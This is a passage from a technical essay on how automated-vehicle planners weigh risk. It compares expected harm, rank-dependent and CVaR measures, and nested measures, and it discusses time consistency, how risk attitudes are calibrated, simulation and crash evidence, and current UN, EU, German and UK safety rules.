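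A planner falls into the first trap if it prepares for a manoeuvre it will not carry out. Suppose that moving across the lane now, in readiness for a swerve, causes discomfort equivalent to a harm of 0.004. The planner accepts this because 0.0150 + 0.004 is less than 0.0199. If the cyclist then pulls out, the car brakes. It would have done better in every possible future by planning to brake from the start, without the preparation.

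The second trap resembles the Independence Money Pump in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose the planner predicts that it will brake if the cyclist appears, and that it can make braking impossible by pulling in just ahead of a lorry. It scores its predicted behaviour at 0.0199 and a forced swerve at 0.0150, so it will accept up to 0.0049 of additional certain harm to rule out braking. If it accepts the full 0.0049, the total expected harm is 0.0124, which is more than for either of the original plans. The car could have swerved without the added harm by choosing not to brake.

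Briggs raises a similar objection about information, using the Allais lotteries. A person with r(p) = p² turns down free news about the draw, even when it comes with a small bonus, because she knows the news would lead her to change her choice. The car would do the same if it could commit now to swinging around the van whether or not anyone is there. Waiting to see has no penalty, but the planner predicts that it would then brake, so it ranks committing now above waiting. This would be hard to defend to an assessor, because safe driving depends heavily on using new sensor information.

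### Three replies and what they mean for the software

Buchak agrees that ignoring one's own later choices is irrational, but thinks someone who follows REU can avoid doing so in two ways. They can settle on a plan at the start and carry it out (resolute choice), or they can predict what they will choose later and make the best first move given that prediction (sophisticated choice).

A resolute planner would have to keep including futures that did not happen. When the cyclist appears, it would still compare 0.0150 with 0.0199, as if the other 99% of cases remained possible, and swerve. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a neater method for CVaR. Once the software has fixed the loss at the edge of the tail, it only has to minimise the expected excess over that threshold. It stores the threshold alongside the state of the world, updates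 it as losses occur, and works backwards from the last decision as usual. In the van example with a 10% tail, the threshold is zero, so the car minimises expected harm after the cyclist appears and swerves as planned.

Gustafsson rejects six versions of resolute choice, and two of his objections apply differently to software than to people. One version holds that a person who has adopted a plan can no longer deviate from it. He replies that people plainly can. A designer, however, can lock a planner into its plan. Gustafsson adds that such a lock is an extra option, which may have its own drawbacks. For a car, the lock would slow its response to real surprises, since the software would need to distinguish a hazard it had planned for from one it had not.

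In another version, people revise their preferences to fit the plan. Gustafsson answers that if they must replace their preferences to avoid exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational. The same objection applies to the stored threshold. After the cyclist appears, the car no longer minimises CVaR over what might happen next, although the designer presumably wanted it to do so in an emergency.

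Resolute choice also needs a starting time. If the planner makes the plan at the start of the trip, almost every emergency is unlikely at that point. With a smooth risk function, the weighting then nearly cancels out. The car stays consistent, but it loses most of its risk aversion and handles emergencies much as an expected-harm planner would. If the planner instead makes the plan when the cyclist appears, the car brakes. REU does not specify which starting time to use.

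Sophisticated choice would make the software work backwards, treating each later decision as fixed when it chooses an earlier one. Near the van, the planner would predict that it will brake and prepare to do so. This avoids wasted preparation, but the planner will still accept a loss to restrict its later choices or to avoid information. Briggs objects that the better sequence was available, because the agent could have taken every step in it. Buchak replies that sophisticated choice makes sense only if we see a person as a series of momentary selves, in which case none of them can choose the whole sequence. She compares the result to a game in which two players each make their best choice given what the other will do, and reach an outcome that both like less than another, which is unfortunate but doesn't make either player irrational.

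This picture fits a planner that starts each cycle with no memory of its earlier plan, but it gives little excuse to the designer, who writes the code for every cycle and can choose the whole sequence.

A third reply is that rationality does not require consistency over time. Buchak cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who holds that what is rational for someone at a given time depends directly only on their mental states at that time. On this view, the software needs no change, and each cycle can choose the manoeuvre with the best current score. The reversal does little damage if preparing for a manoeuvre has no downside. But an assessor could not rely on the plan at one moment to show what the car would do a second later, even if every prediction proved accurate.

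### Axioms for a robot's attitude to risk

Engineers approached the problem of consistency differently. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, proposed conditions that any sensible measure of a robot's risk should meet. They imagine a certification agency that measures a robot's risk by how much money its owner must deposit to cover the costs the robot may cause.

| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit |
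|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit. |
| Translation invariance | An extra cost that is certain raises the deposit by exactly that amount. |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit. |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits. |
| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, their deposits add up exactly. |
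| Law invariance | Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit. |

Some popular measures fail these tests. One adds the variance of the cost to its average to penalize unpredictability. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first scores 3.75 and the second 3.44, so the measure ranks the second as better even though it is never cheaper. The first controller scores worse because its lower cost in the best case increases its variance.

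Value at risk, another popular measure, measures only the loss at the edge of the tail, not how bad losses get beyond it. In one example, a planner that minimizes value at risk lets a cost with a 20% chance of occurring rise from 3 to ten billion because this lowers a different possible cost from 2 to 1.99. Limits on the probability of exceeding a given loss have the same weakness.

The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly those that average CVaR over different tail sizes. REU with a convex risk function belongs to this class if the costs are harms on a fixed severity scale. For r(p) = p², the average weights each tail in proportion to its size α. Expected cost and worst-case cost also satisfy all six axioms, so a designer cannot use them to choose between expected harm and REU.

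Entropic risk satisfies only monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance, so it lacks positive homogeneity. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by comparing it to a change of units, such as converting pounds into dollars. The comparison is less convincing for deaths, because killing two people instead of one is more than a change of units. A designer who thinks that severity should rise faster than the number of victims therefore has a reason to reject positive homogeneity.

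For decisions over time, Majumdar and Pavone add two requirements. The first, which they call the local property, is that a robot's decision should not depend on scenarios it knows cannot occur. Resolute choice violates a similar principle that Gustafsson relies on. The second, time consistency, is that if one prospect is less risky than another in every possible state of the world at the next step, it should also be less risky now.

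*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a small example of a risk measure that violates time consistency. Two events can each go "up" or "down". The cost is 100 if they differ and zero if they match. The chance of "up" is either 40% or 60%, the same for both events, and the planner assumes whichever is worse. Before the first event, both assumptions give an expected cost of 48. After the first event, whichever way it went, the worse assumption gives a 60% chance of a mismatch and an expected cost of 60. A planner using this rule would therefore reject a certain cost of 50 at the start, but would always prefer it to the remaining risk after the first event.

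### Weighing risk one stage at a time

The usual engineering remedy applies the risk measure repeatedly, from the last stage back to the first, instead of once to the total. The operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for sequential decisions in 2010. If Z₀, Z₁ and so on are the costs at each stage, the nested score is

$$Z_0 + \rho_0\bigl(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \cdots + \rho_{N-1}(Z_N)\cdots)\bigr)$$

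Each ρ measures risk over a single stage. The planner reduces everything uncertain after a given point to one number, then treats that number as a cost when it evaluates the previous stage. Chow and Pavone cite Ruszczyński's theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure has this form.

Near the van, the planner first scores the situation after the cyclist appears, where braking is worth 1 and swerving 1.39. It then applies the 1% chance to these numbers:

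$$\text{brake: } 0.0199\times 1 = 0.0199, \qquad \text{swerve: } 0.0199\times 1.3875 = 0.0276$$

Braking is now better both beforehand and afterwards, so the planner prepares to brake and then brakes. It also has no reason to avoid looking behind the van. This consistency raises expected harm by a third, from 0.0075 to 0.0100.

Nesting can also make the car more cautious just because the software describes the same danger in more stages. Suppose swerving has only a 10% chance of causing the injury of severity 5. In a single stage, swerving scores 5 × 0.19 = 0.95, so the car swerves. Now suppose the model splits that chance into a 20% chance that the tyres lose their grip and a 50% chance that the skid then ends in a crash. The nested score is 5 × 0.36 × 0.75 = 1.35, so the car brakes. The probability and severity of the crash are unchanged, and the car makes no decision between the skid and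 the crash.

The effect can become very large. The table shows the nested weight of an accident that has a 1% chance overall and happens only if the danger continues through every stage, with the same chance of continuing at each stage.

| Number of stages | Weight of the 1% chance, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 40 | 62% |

Forty stages would cover four seconds of planning in steps of a tenth of a second. CVaR can become extreme in even fewer stages. With a 10% tail, a 1% chance of an accident gets a weight of 10% if it is evaluated in one stage. If the same 1% is made up of two successive 10% chances, each gets a weight of 1, and the planner treats the accident as certain.

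If the accident can instead happen at any step, the nested weight under r(p) = p² stays at 2.0% however many steps there are, because squaring the chance of getting through each step safely and multiplying the results is the same as squaring the chance of getting through them all. A nested planner is therefore especially cautious about dangers that build up through a chain of events, such as a ball rolling into the road, a child following it and the brakes failing to stop the car in time.

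Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures but concede that they are harder to interpret than a single measure of the total cost. An assessor can understand "the average of the worst 10% of outcomes" more easily than the worst 10% of numbers that are themselves averages of worst cases. A manufacturer that doubled its planner's update rate could also make its cars more cautious without meaning to. A designer can limit this by defining stages as points where the car has a real choice, and by keeping those points fixed when the hardware changes.

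### Why expected harm and entropic risk avoid the reversal

Expected harm gives the same answer whether the planner calculates it all at once or in stages. Let q be the chance that the cyclist appears. If nobody is hurt otherwise, then for each manoeuvre

$$E_{\text{before}} = q\,E_{\text{after}}$$

The expected harms of braking and swerving are multiplied by the same q, so whichever option is better afterwards was also better beforehand. Any harm that occurs even without the cyclist adds the same amount to both scores. The argument works for any fixed severity scale, including one that rises steeply with the number of deaths, because the planner still minimises an expectation.

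With a power scale, the planner has to keep counting harm that has already happened, because deaths that no choice can prevent may still change the ranking of manoeuvres. If it stopped counting the first death halfway through a pile-up, it might change its plan. Entropic risk ranks manoeuvres by expected harm on an exponential scale, where such deaths don't affect the ranking, so the planner can avoid this reversal without counting them.

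With a coefficient λ of 0.2, braking near the van has an entropic score of 0.0111 beforehand and 1 afterwards, while swerving has scores of 0.0129 and 1.15. Braking scores lower both times, so the car plans to brake and does. If λ is below about 0.135, it plans to swerve and does. Nesting would not change these scores, so the designer need not worry about the number of stages. Engineers have long used this property. According to *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*, Howard and Matheson published a stage-by-stage method for exponential utility in 1972.

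Some planners, including that of Tolksdorf and colleagues, discount later risks, which complicates replanning. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that a planner can calculate the entropic risk of the discounted total exactly, but only if its coefficient λ shrinks at the discount rate. If the discount is 1% per tenth of a second, λ has to fall by a third over four seconds. A nested version that keeps λ constant is more cautious, and the worst-case gap between the two grows with the planning horizon.

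### Consistent risk in recent planners

Chow and Pavone built nested risk into model predictive control, which replans after every step. They proved that their controller keeps the system stable and reduced each round of planning to a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Their proofs cover linear systems with a fixed list of possible disturbances, whose probabilities do not depend on what has happened so far. Traffic does not meet this last condition, because a cyclist who has begun to pull out will probably continue. A sequel, *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017), also covers only nested measures.

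A car may depart from its plan even if its risk measure is consistent. Each time the controller replans, its horizon moves forward, and a danger that was just too far ahead to count may come into range. An expected-harm planner can change its plan for the same reason.

Some newer planners apply CVaR to whole futures and replan as they go, which leaves them open to the reversal near the van. *RCSP* (2026), a method for robot navigation, scores each velocity command by its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of the danger along the whole simulated path. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* also averages over the worst sampled futures, and it checks safety at only ten selected moments to reduce computing time. Nesting would take much more computation, because the planner would need the possible futures from every intermediate situation. With ten branches at each of five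 stages, it would need 100,000 futures. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a method that takes less computation. It limits the CVaR of each step and derives that limit from a safety guarantee over a longer window.

Another way to make CVaR consistent is to let the tail level change as events unfold. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a study of software that learns to offset financial losses, credits this result to Godin (2016) but notes that the right sequence of levels is hard to find. It is easy to find in the van example because all the futures with a cyclist lie within the worst 10%, so the tail has to widen to 100% once the cyclist appears. CVaR at 100% is expected harm, so the car swerves, as the resolute planner did.

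This approach can fail in more complicated problems. Earlier researchers had found cases where a well-known procedure, which assigns a new tail level to each possible next state, returned the wrong policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces these errors to tail levels that contradict one another, and proves that no single policy of this kind can be optimal for every initial level of risk aversion. A manufacturer that offered passengers a choice of risk settings could not count on one such policy to be optimal for every setting.

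Time consistency alone is also weak evidence that a car's attitude to risk is reasonable. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows how to construct nested measures that make any given policy time-consistent, provided that no other policy is uniformly better. In the van example, always braking is consistent under nested REU, while always swerving is consistent under expected harm. An assessor therefore still has to determine how much extra harm a time-consistent planner's caution causes.

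## Setting the strength of risk aversion and testing the planner

Someone who sets or audits a planner's objective has to settle the severity scale first, then the weight of harm relative to delay, and only then decide whether the planner needs a risk function. The order matters because a risk function can hide mistakes in the other two settings. For example, if a planner counts a full car as one person, a designer may notice that it gives too little weight to grave accidents and add risk weighting instead of correcting the passenger count.

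Setting the severity scale means deciding how a serious injury compares with a death, whether two deaths count exactly twice as much as one, and how many people to assume are in a vehicle the planner cannot see into. The price of harm then determines how long the car will wait to avoid a given risk. Assessors will probably find the waits easier to judge than the price. At the prices in the earlier cyclist example, a car that minimises expected cost waits up to 51 seconds to avoid a one-in-50-million chance of a death, and up to 43 minutes to avoid a one-in-a-million chance.

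To find out whether risk weighting adds anything, the designer can run an expected-harm planner and a risk-weighted planner on the same recorded scenes. If the risk function is r(p) = p^k, the expected-harm planner must weight harm k times as heavily so that both planners wait equally long. Otherwise, the designer would mistake the benefits of slower driving for benefits of the risk function. The remaining differences will mostly occur where an accident is likely. For each, the designer should record how much expected harm the risk-averse choice adds and how much it lowers the chance of the worst outcome. If the planners rarely differ, the designer can leave out the risk function.

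### Measuring a risk function

If the designer does want a risk function, its strength has to come from somewhere, and one option is to measure people's attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues review the methods that economists use. A price list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury presents ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both have the same chance p of paying the higher amount, and p rises from 10% on the first line to 100% on the last. For someone who values every dollar equally, risk-weighted expected utility (REU) favours the riskier lottery once

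$$0.10 + 3.75\,r(p) > 1.60 + 0.40\,r(p) \iff r(p) > 0.448$$

A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery on the fifth line, and someone with r(p) = p² switches on the seventh. A switch on the seventh line implies an exponent k between about 1.6 and 2.3. But a person with no risk function, for whom the value of money grows with its square root, would also switch on the seventh line, so the list measures caution without showing whether it comes from the risk function or from how the person values money.

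Researchers can also present pairs of lotteries in random order. People find this easier, but inferring their attitude to risk then requires a statistical model. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues instead asked people a single question, which was how much of a €100,000 prize they would put into an investment equally likely to double or halve. Someone who values every euro equally would invest everything if k is below about 1.6 and nothing if it is higher. An answer of €40,000 must therefore come partly from something other than r, such as each extra euro being worth less to the person than the last.

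These methods give conflicting results. A review by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, found that the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method. It also found no consistent pattern for losses, which include accidents. Holt and Laury's own experiments found more risk aversion when people played for real money than for imaginary stakes. This matters here because researchers can only ask about imaginary crashes. In Dohmen's surveys, people's attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and finance had correlations of about 0.5, so an r measured with money is a poor guide to how someone wants a car to behave.

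Because of these problems, Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using hypothetical lotteries to calibrate AI agents. They prefer to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and to sort the respondents into broad classes. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, these ratings predicted behaviour fairly well. A manufacturer could use them to match passengers to a few comfort settings, but no formula converts a rating into a value of k.

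### Driving choices that separate r from the severity scale

Questions about accidents can separate r from the severity scale if they vary how likely the accidents are. The researcher first asks a person what chance of a graver injury seems as bad as a 1% chance of a lesser one. Both injuries are rare, so a smooth r nearly cancels out of the comparison, and the answer depends almost entirely on the severity scale. If the answer is 0.5%, the graver injury is about twice as bad.

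The researcher then makes the lesser injury certain and repeats the question. Someone who minimises expected harm will now answer 50%. An answer of 29% means that a 29% chance has a weight of one half, so r(0.71) = 0.5, which fits r(p) = p².

If the loss weights are steep, the researcher needs to ask a further question, because steep weights do not cancel out when rare accidents are compared. The researcher can ask how much longer the car should wait behind a cyclist if a very small risk of killing the cyclist becomes ten times as large. The possible death is the same in both cases, so the severity scale does not affect the answer.

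| Attitude | Chance of graver injury equal to a 1% chance of the lesser | Chance equal to the lesser injury for certain | Longer wait for ten times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, graver injury 2 times as bad | 0.50% | 50% | 10 times |
| Expected harm, graver injury 3.2 times as bad | 0.31% | 31% | 10 times |
| r(p) = p², graver injury 2 times as bad | 0.50% | 29% | 10 times |
| Loss weight p^0.6, graver injury 2 times as bad | 0.31% | 31% | 4 times |

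Without the question about waiting, a person with the steep loss weight would look the same as someone who simply thinks the graver injury is 3.2 times as bad. The question assumes that every minute of waiting counts the same. People may also struggle to tell a one-in-50-million risk from a one-in-5-million risk, though a planner does not. An assessor can turn all three questions into artificial scenes, test the software on them, and learn what its objective does without seeing the code.

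### When the probabilities are wrong

In Thoma's lane-change case, suppose the planner estimates a 0.1% chance of a crash from changing lanes, but the true chance is three times higher. It then equals the 0.3% risk of staying in lane, and changing lanes has twice the expected deaths. Staying in lane becomes the better choice once the chance of a crash from changing lanes passes 0.15%, and a risk function barely changes that threshold.

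| Risk function | Chance of a crash above which the car should stay |
|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected harm) | 0.1500% |
| r(p) = p² | 0.1499% |
| r(p) = p³ | 0.1498% |
| r(p) = p^10 | 0.1490% |
| r(p) = p^100 | 0.1389% |

Even k = 100, far above any plausible value, lowers the threshold by only 7%. The steep loss weight p^0.6 keeps the car in its lane when the estimated chance of a crash is 0.1%. But if that estimate were three times too high, and the true chance were 0.033%, changing lanes would be better even with that weight.

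Errors of this size can come from the choice of formula alone. Geisslinger's planner takes the probability of a collision to be the share of predicted positions that lie under the car's footprint. Li and Okhrin first check whether the two road users would overlap if both followed their expected paths. If so, they convert the distance between the two road users, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide will pass a pedestrian half a metre across. The pedestrian's expected position is 1 metre to the side of the car's centre, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in every direction. Geisslinger's method gives a 23% chance of a collision, and Li and Okhrin's gives 88%. If the expected position is 20 centimetres further away, the expected outlines no longer overlap, and the figures become 22% and zero.

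Testing can rule out such errors only slowly. If the true chance of a crash is 0.3%, a car will complete 1,000 lane changes without a crash about 5% of the time. Engineers who estimate the chance at 0.1% therefore need about 1,000 crash-free trials to be reasonably sure they haven't underestimated it by a factor of three. For an estimate of one in 50 million, they would need about 50 million crash-free trials.

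### Safety margins for unreliable estimates

A designer may want the car to be more careful where its estimates are less reliable. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish this attitude, ambiguity aversion, from an aversion to bad outcomes. Someone who is only ambiguity-averse dislikes uncertain odds but does not mind a gamble with known odds. REU requires a single definite probability for each outcome, and it can recommend caution even when betting on a fair coin.

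Suppose that engineers trust the 0.3% risk to the pedestrian but know the 0.1% risk of the crash only to within a factor of three. An ambiguity-averse planner might use the highest credible figure, 0.3%, and stay in its lane. A planner with no aversion to risk or ambiguity might also stay. If the true chance of a crash is equally likely to be 0.033% or 0.3%, its average is 0.167%, and changing lanes leads to 0.0033 expected deaths, compared with 0.0030 for staying. The average is above 0.1% because tripling a risk adds more than dividing it by three removes. The designer should therefore check that the planner averages over this uncertainty before adding any margin.

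A margin should shrink as engineers collect better data, but r should not. If a car stays just as cautious after they have measured a risk precisely, the caution comes from the severity scale, the price of harm or the risk function.

Like a risk function, a margin applied equally to every collision probability makes the car wait longer to avoid rare accidents without changing how it ranks them. If the planner triples every probability, the car waits three times as long to avoid each accident. A margin affects which accident the car avoids only if it is larger for the less reliable estimate. A designer who combines a threefold margin with r(p) = p² multiplies the wait by six, from 51 seconds to about five minutes, and may not notice that the two settings have the same effect.

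### Signs of a badly set objective

A car that freezes is the most visible sign of too much caution. Waiting makes sense if the danger will pass, as when a cyclist is about to turn off. At a busy junction, the risk of pulling out may be the same in ten minutes as it is now, and a planner that still keeps the car waiting gives that risk too much weight. An assessor can test for this with scenes in which waiting never lowers the risk. The UN's new rules on automated driving also address the problem. Their supporting documents, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, include the drafters' guidance on "unreasonable disruption of traffic".

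Risk can also move from one group of road users to another while the total falls. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote Goodall's example of automated vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall but may still be unacceptable. An assessor therefore needs separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and people in other cars.

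Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". A manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking, which makes the car safer, and then a computer driver that makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car still compares well with older cars that lack the braking system. Good brakes and sensors could mask the effects of a bad objective in the same way, so a fair test must run both objectives on the same car.

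Objectives with different names may produce the same driving. A manufacturer might advertise a planner as risk-averse even though, in every ordinary scene, it chooses the same manoeuvre as an expected-harm planner and differs only in waiting longer. Asking the three questions about injuries and waiting would reveal this, as would counting the recorded scenes in which the two objectives lead to different manoeuvres after the price of harm has been adjusted.

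### Evidence from simulation

Li and Okhrin's reinforcement-learning study shows how much a planner can gain from counting risk at all. They trained driving agents on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested them on 75 others. Some agents learned only from rewards for driving well, which included penalties for collisions. Others also had a separate penalty for either everyone's risk or only the car's own. The table gives average risk scores in the test scenes. For agents with a limit on the risk penalty, it shows the results under the strictest limit.

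| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| No separate cost for risk | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Everyone's risk as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Everyone's risk limited, no extra replay of rare events | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Everyone's risk limited, with extra replay | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Own risk only limited, with extra replay | 0.099 | 0.041 |

The full method cut the risk to others by 82%, but the change of objective accounts for only part of this. Adding everyone's risk as a penalty to an otherwise ordinary agent cut it by 60%, and the rest of the gain came from the way the agent learned. A penalty for the car's own risk did almost as well as the penalty for everyone's risk (0.164), even though it left out the risk to other people.

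Extra replay helped that learning a great deal, but it is not a form of risk aversion. The software replays experiences more often when it predicted them poorly, and compensates by giving each replay less weight. This correction is partial at first and nearly complete by the end of training, when an event replayed ten times too often counts about a tenth as much each time. The agent therefore gets better at estimating how bad rare events are, while their weight in the objective stays about the same.

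The study cannot settle the choice between expected harm and risk aversion. Its measure of everyone's risk combines expected harm with Geisslinger's equality and worst-case terms, and Li and Okhrin did not test those terms separately. They also scored the agents with the same risk formula they used in training, so an error in the formula would affect both. The scores varied widely around their averages (0.071 ± 0.074 for the best agent), and some comparisons changed with the limit. With the loosest limit, the agent that counted only its own risk faced less risk itself than the agent that counted everyone's (0.025 against 0.031).

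Geisslinger's simulations come closer to a direct comparison. In them, the expected-harm planner caused about half the total harm of the worst-case planner, but they did not include a moderately risk-averse planner. Testing one would require many scenes in which a crash is likely, since the planners would rarely behave differently elsewhere.

### What crash data can show

Waymo publishes the most extensive record from real roads. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and the company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

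| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

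Serious crashes fell by more than injury crashes as a whole, as one would expect from a planner that weights severity heavily. However, Waymo's figures imply only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts serious crashes differently from injury crashes as a whole. It adjusts the human figures for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, but makes no such adjustment for serious crashes. It counts one of its own crashes as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

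Even a precise figure would measure the whole system, because crashes depend on what the sensors detect, how well the software predicts other people, how fast the car drives, how quickly it brakes and where the company operates. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The reduction also varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%. Many things besides the weight the planner gives to severe accidents could explain that difference, including how other drivers behave behind a Waymo.

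To test the objective alone, a company would have to run two versions of the software that differ in nothing else. If one version had 10% fewer injury crashes than the other, each would need to drive about 2.2 billion miles for a good chance of detecting the difference, eight times the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026. Deaths are rarer still, at an American average of about one per 74 million miles according to Koopman and Widen, and only a fraction of fatal crashes kill two people. Road data can therefore show that a car is safe overall and reveal an objective that works very badly, but a company cannot use them to choose between expected harm and moderate risk aversion. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough, a judgement it makes in a safety case before each release.

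### What the rules require

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It is central to the new UN rules. In June 2026, countries adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems and an identical text under a second international agreement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes the regulation's final amendments. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring them on the road.

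The January draft required a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses this driver as a general benchmark. Under that guidance, manufacturers must explain how they apply the benchmark, and no method is presumed better than another.

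Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the same draft, finds no quantitative performance requirements. Under the draft, the system "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Taken literally, this puts avoiding a collision ahead of limiting its severity, the same priority Goodall's car follows when it accelerates for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle. A manufacturer could reply that a collision is already unavoidable when its probability is 99%, but the wording Sidley quotes doesn't specify how likely a collision must be to count as unavoidable.

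European Union rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), a risk is unreasonable under these rules if it is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The rules require the car to minimise risk and prioritise protecting human life, but they don't define risk. The review predates the current consolidated version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), dated 24 March 2026.

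German law is less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found that some passages seem to forbid any danger to life, a standard no moving car could meet, while others accept the ordinary risks of traffic. One passage calls for a car as safe as human drivers, and another for a safer one. The German rules also require a car at a junction to stay at least three seconds from a collision, unless a systematic safety evaluation justifies a shorter time. This limit applies regardless of how severe the collision would be.

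The term "positive risk balance" also comes from Germany, where a national ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justified only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen consider this condition necessary but not sufficient, partly because total harm can fall while the risk to one group rises.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "acceptably safe standard", at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must set out the details in safety principles. When Nolte and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no detailed regulations under the act.

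As these sources describe them, none of the rules prescribes a formula for combining probability with severity or forbids giving grave accidents extra weight. They could still exclude extreme settings, such as a planner so cautious that it blocks traffic or one that causes more harm than a careful driver would. Moderate risk aversion would pass easily. If a fleet caused 18% of the harm that human drivers cause, a risk function with k = 2 could at most double that to 36%, and the risk balance would remain strongly positive. An assessor who wants to know how much extra expected harm, if any, the planner accepts to avoid grave accidents will have to ask for that figure in the safety case.
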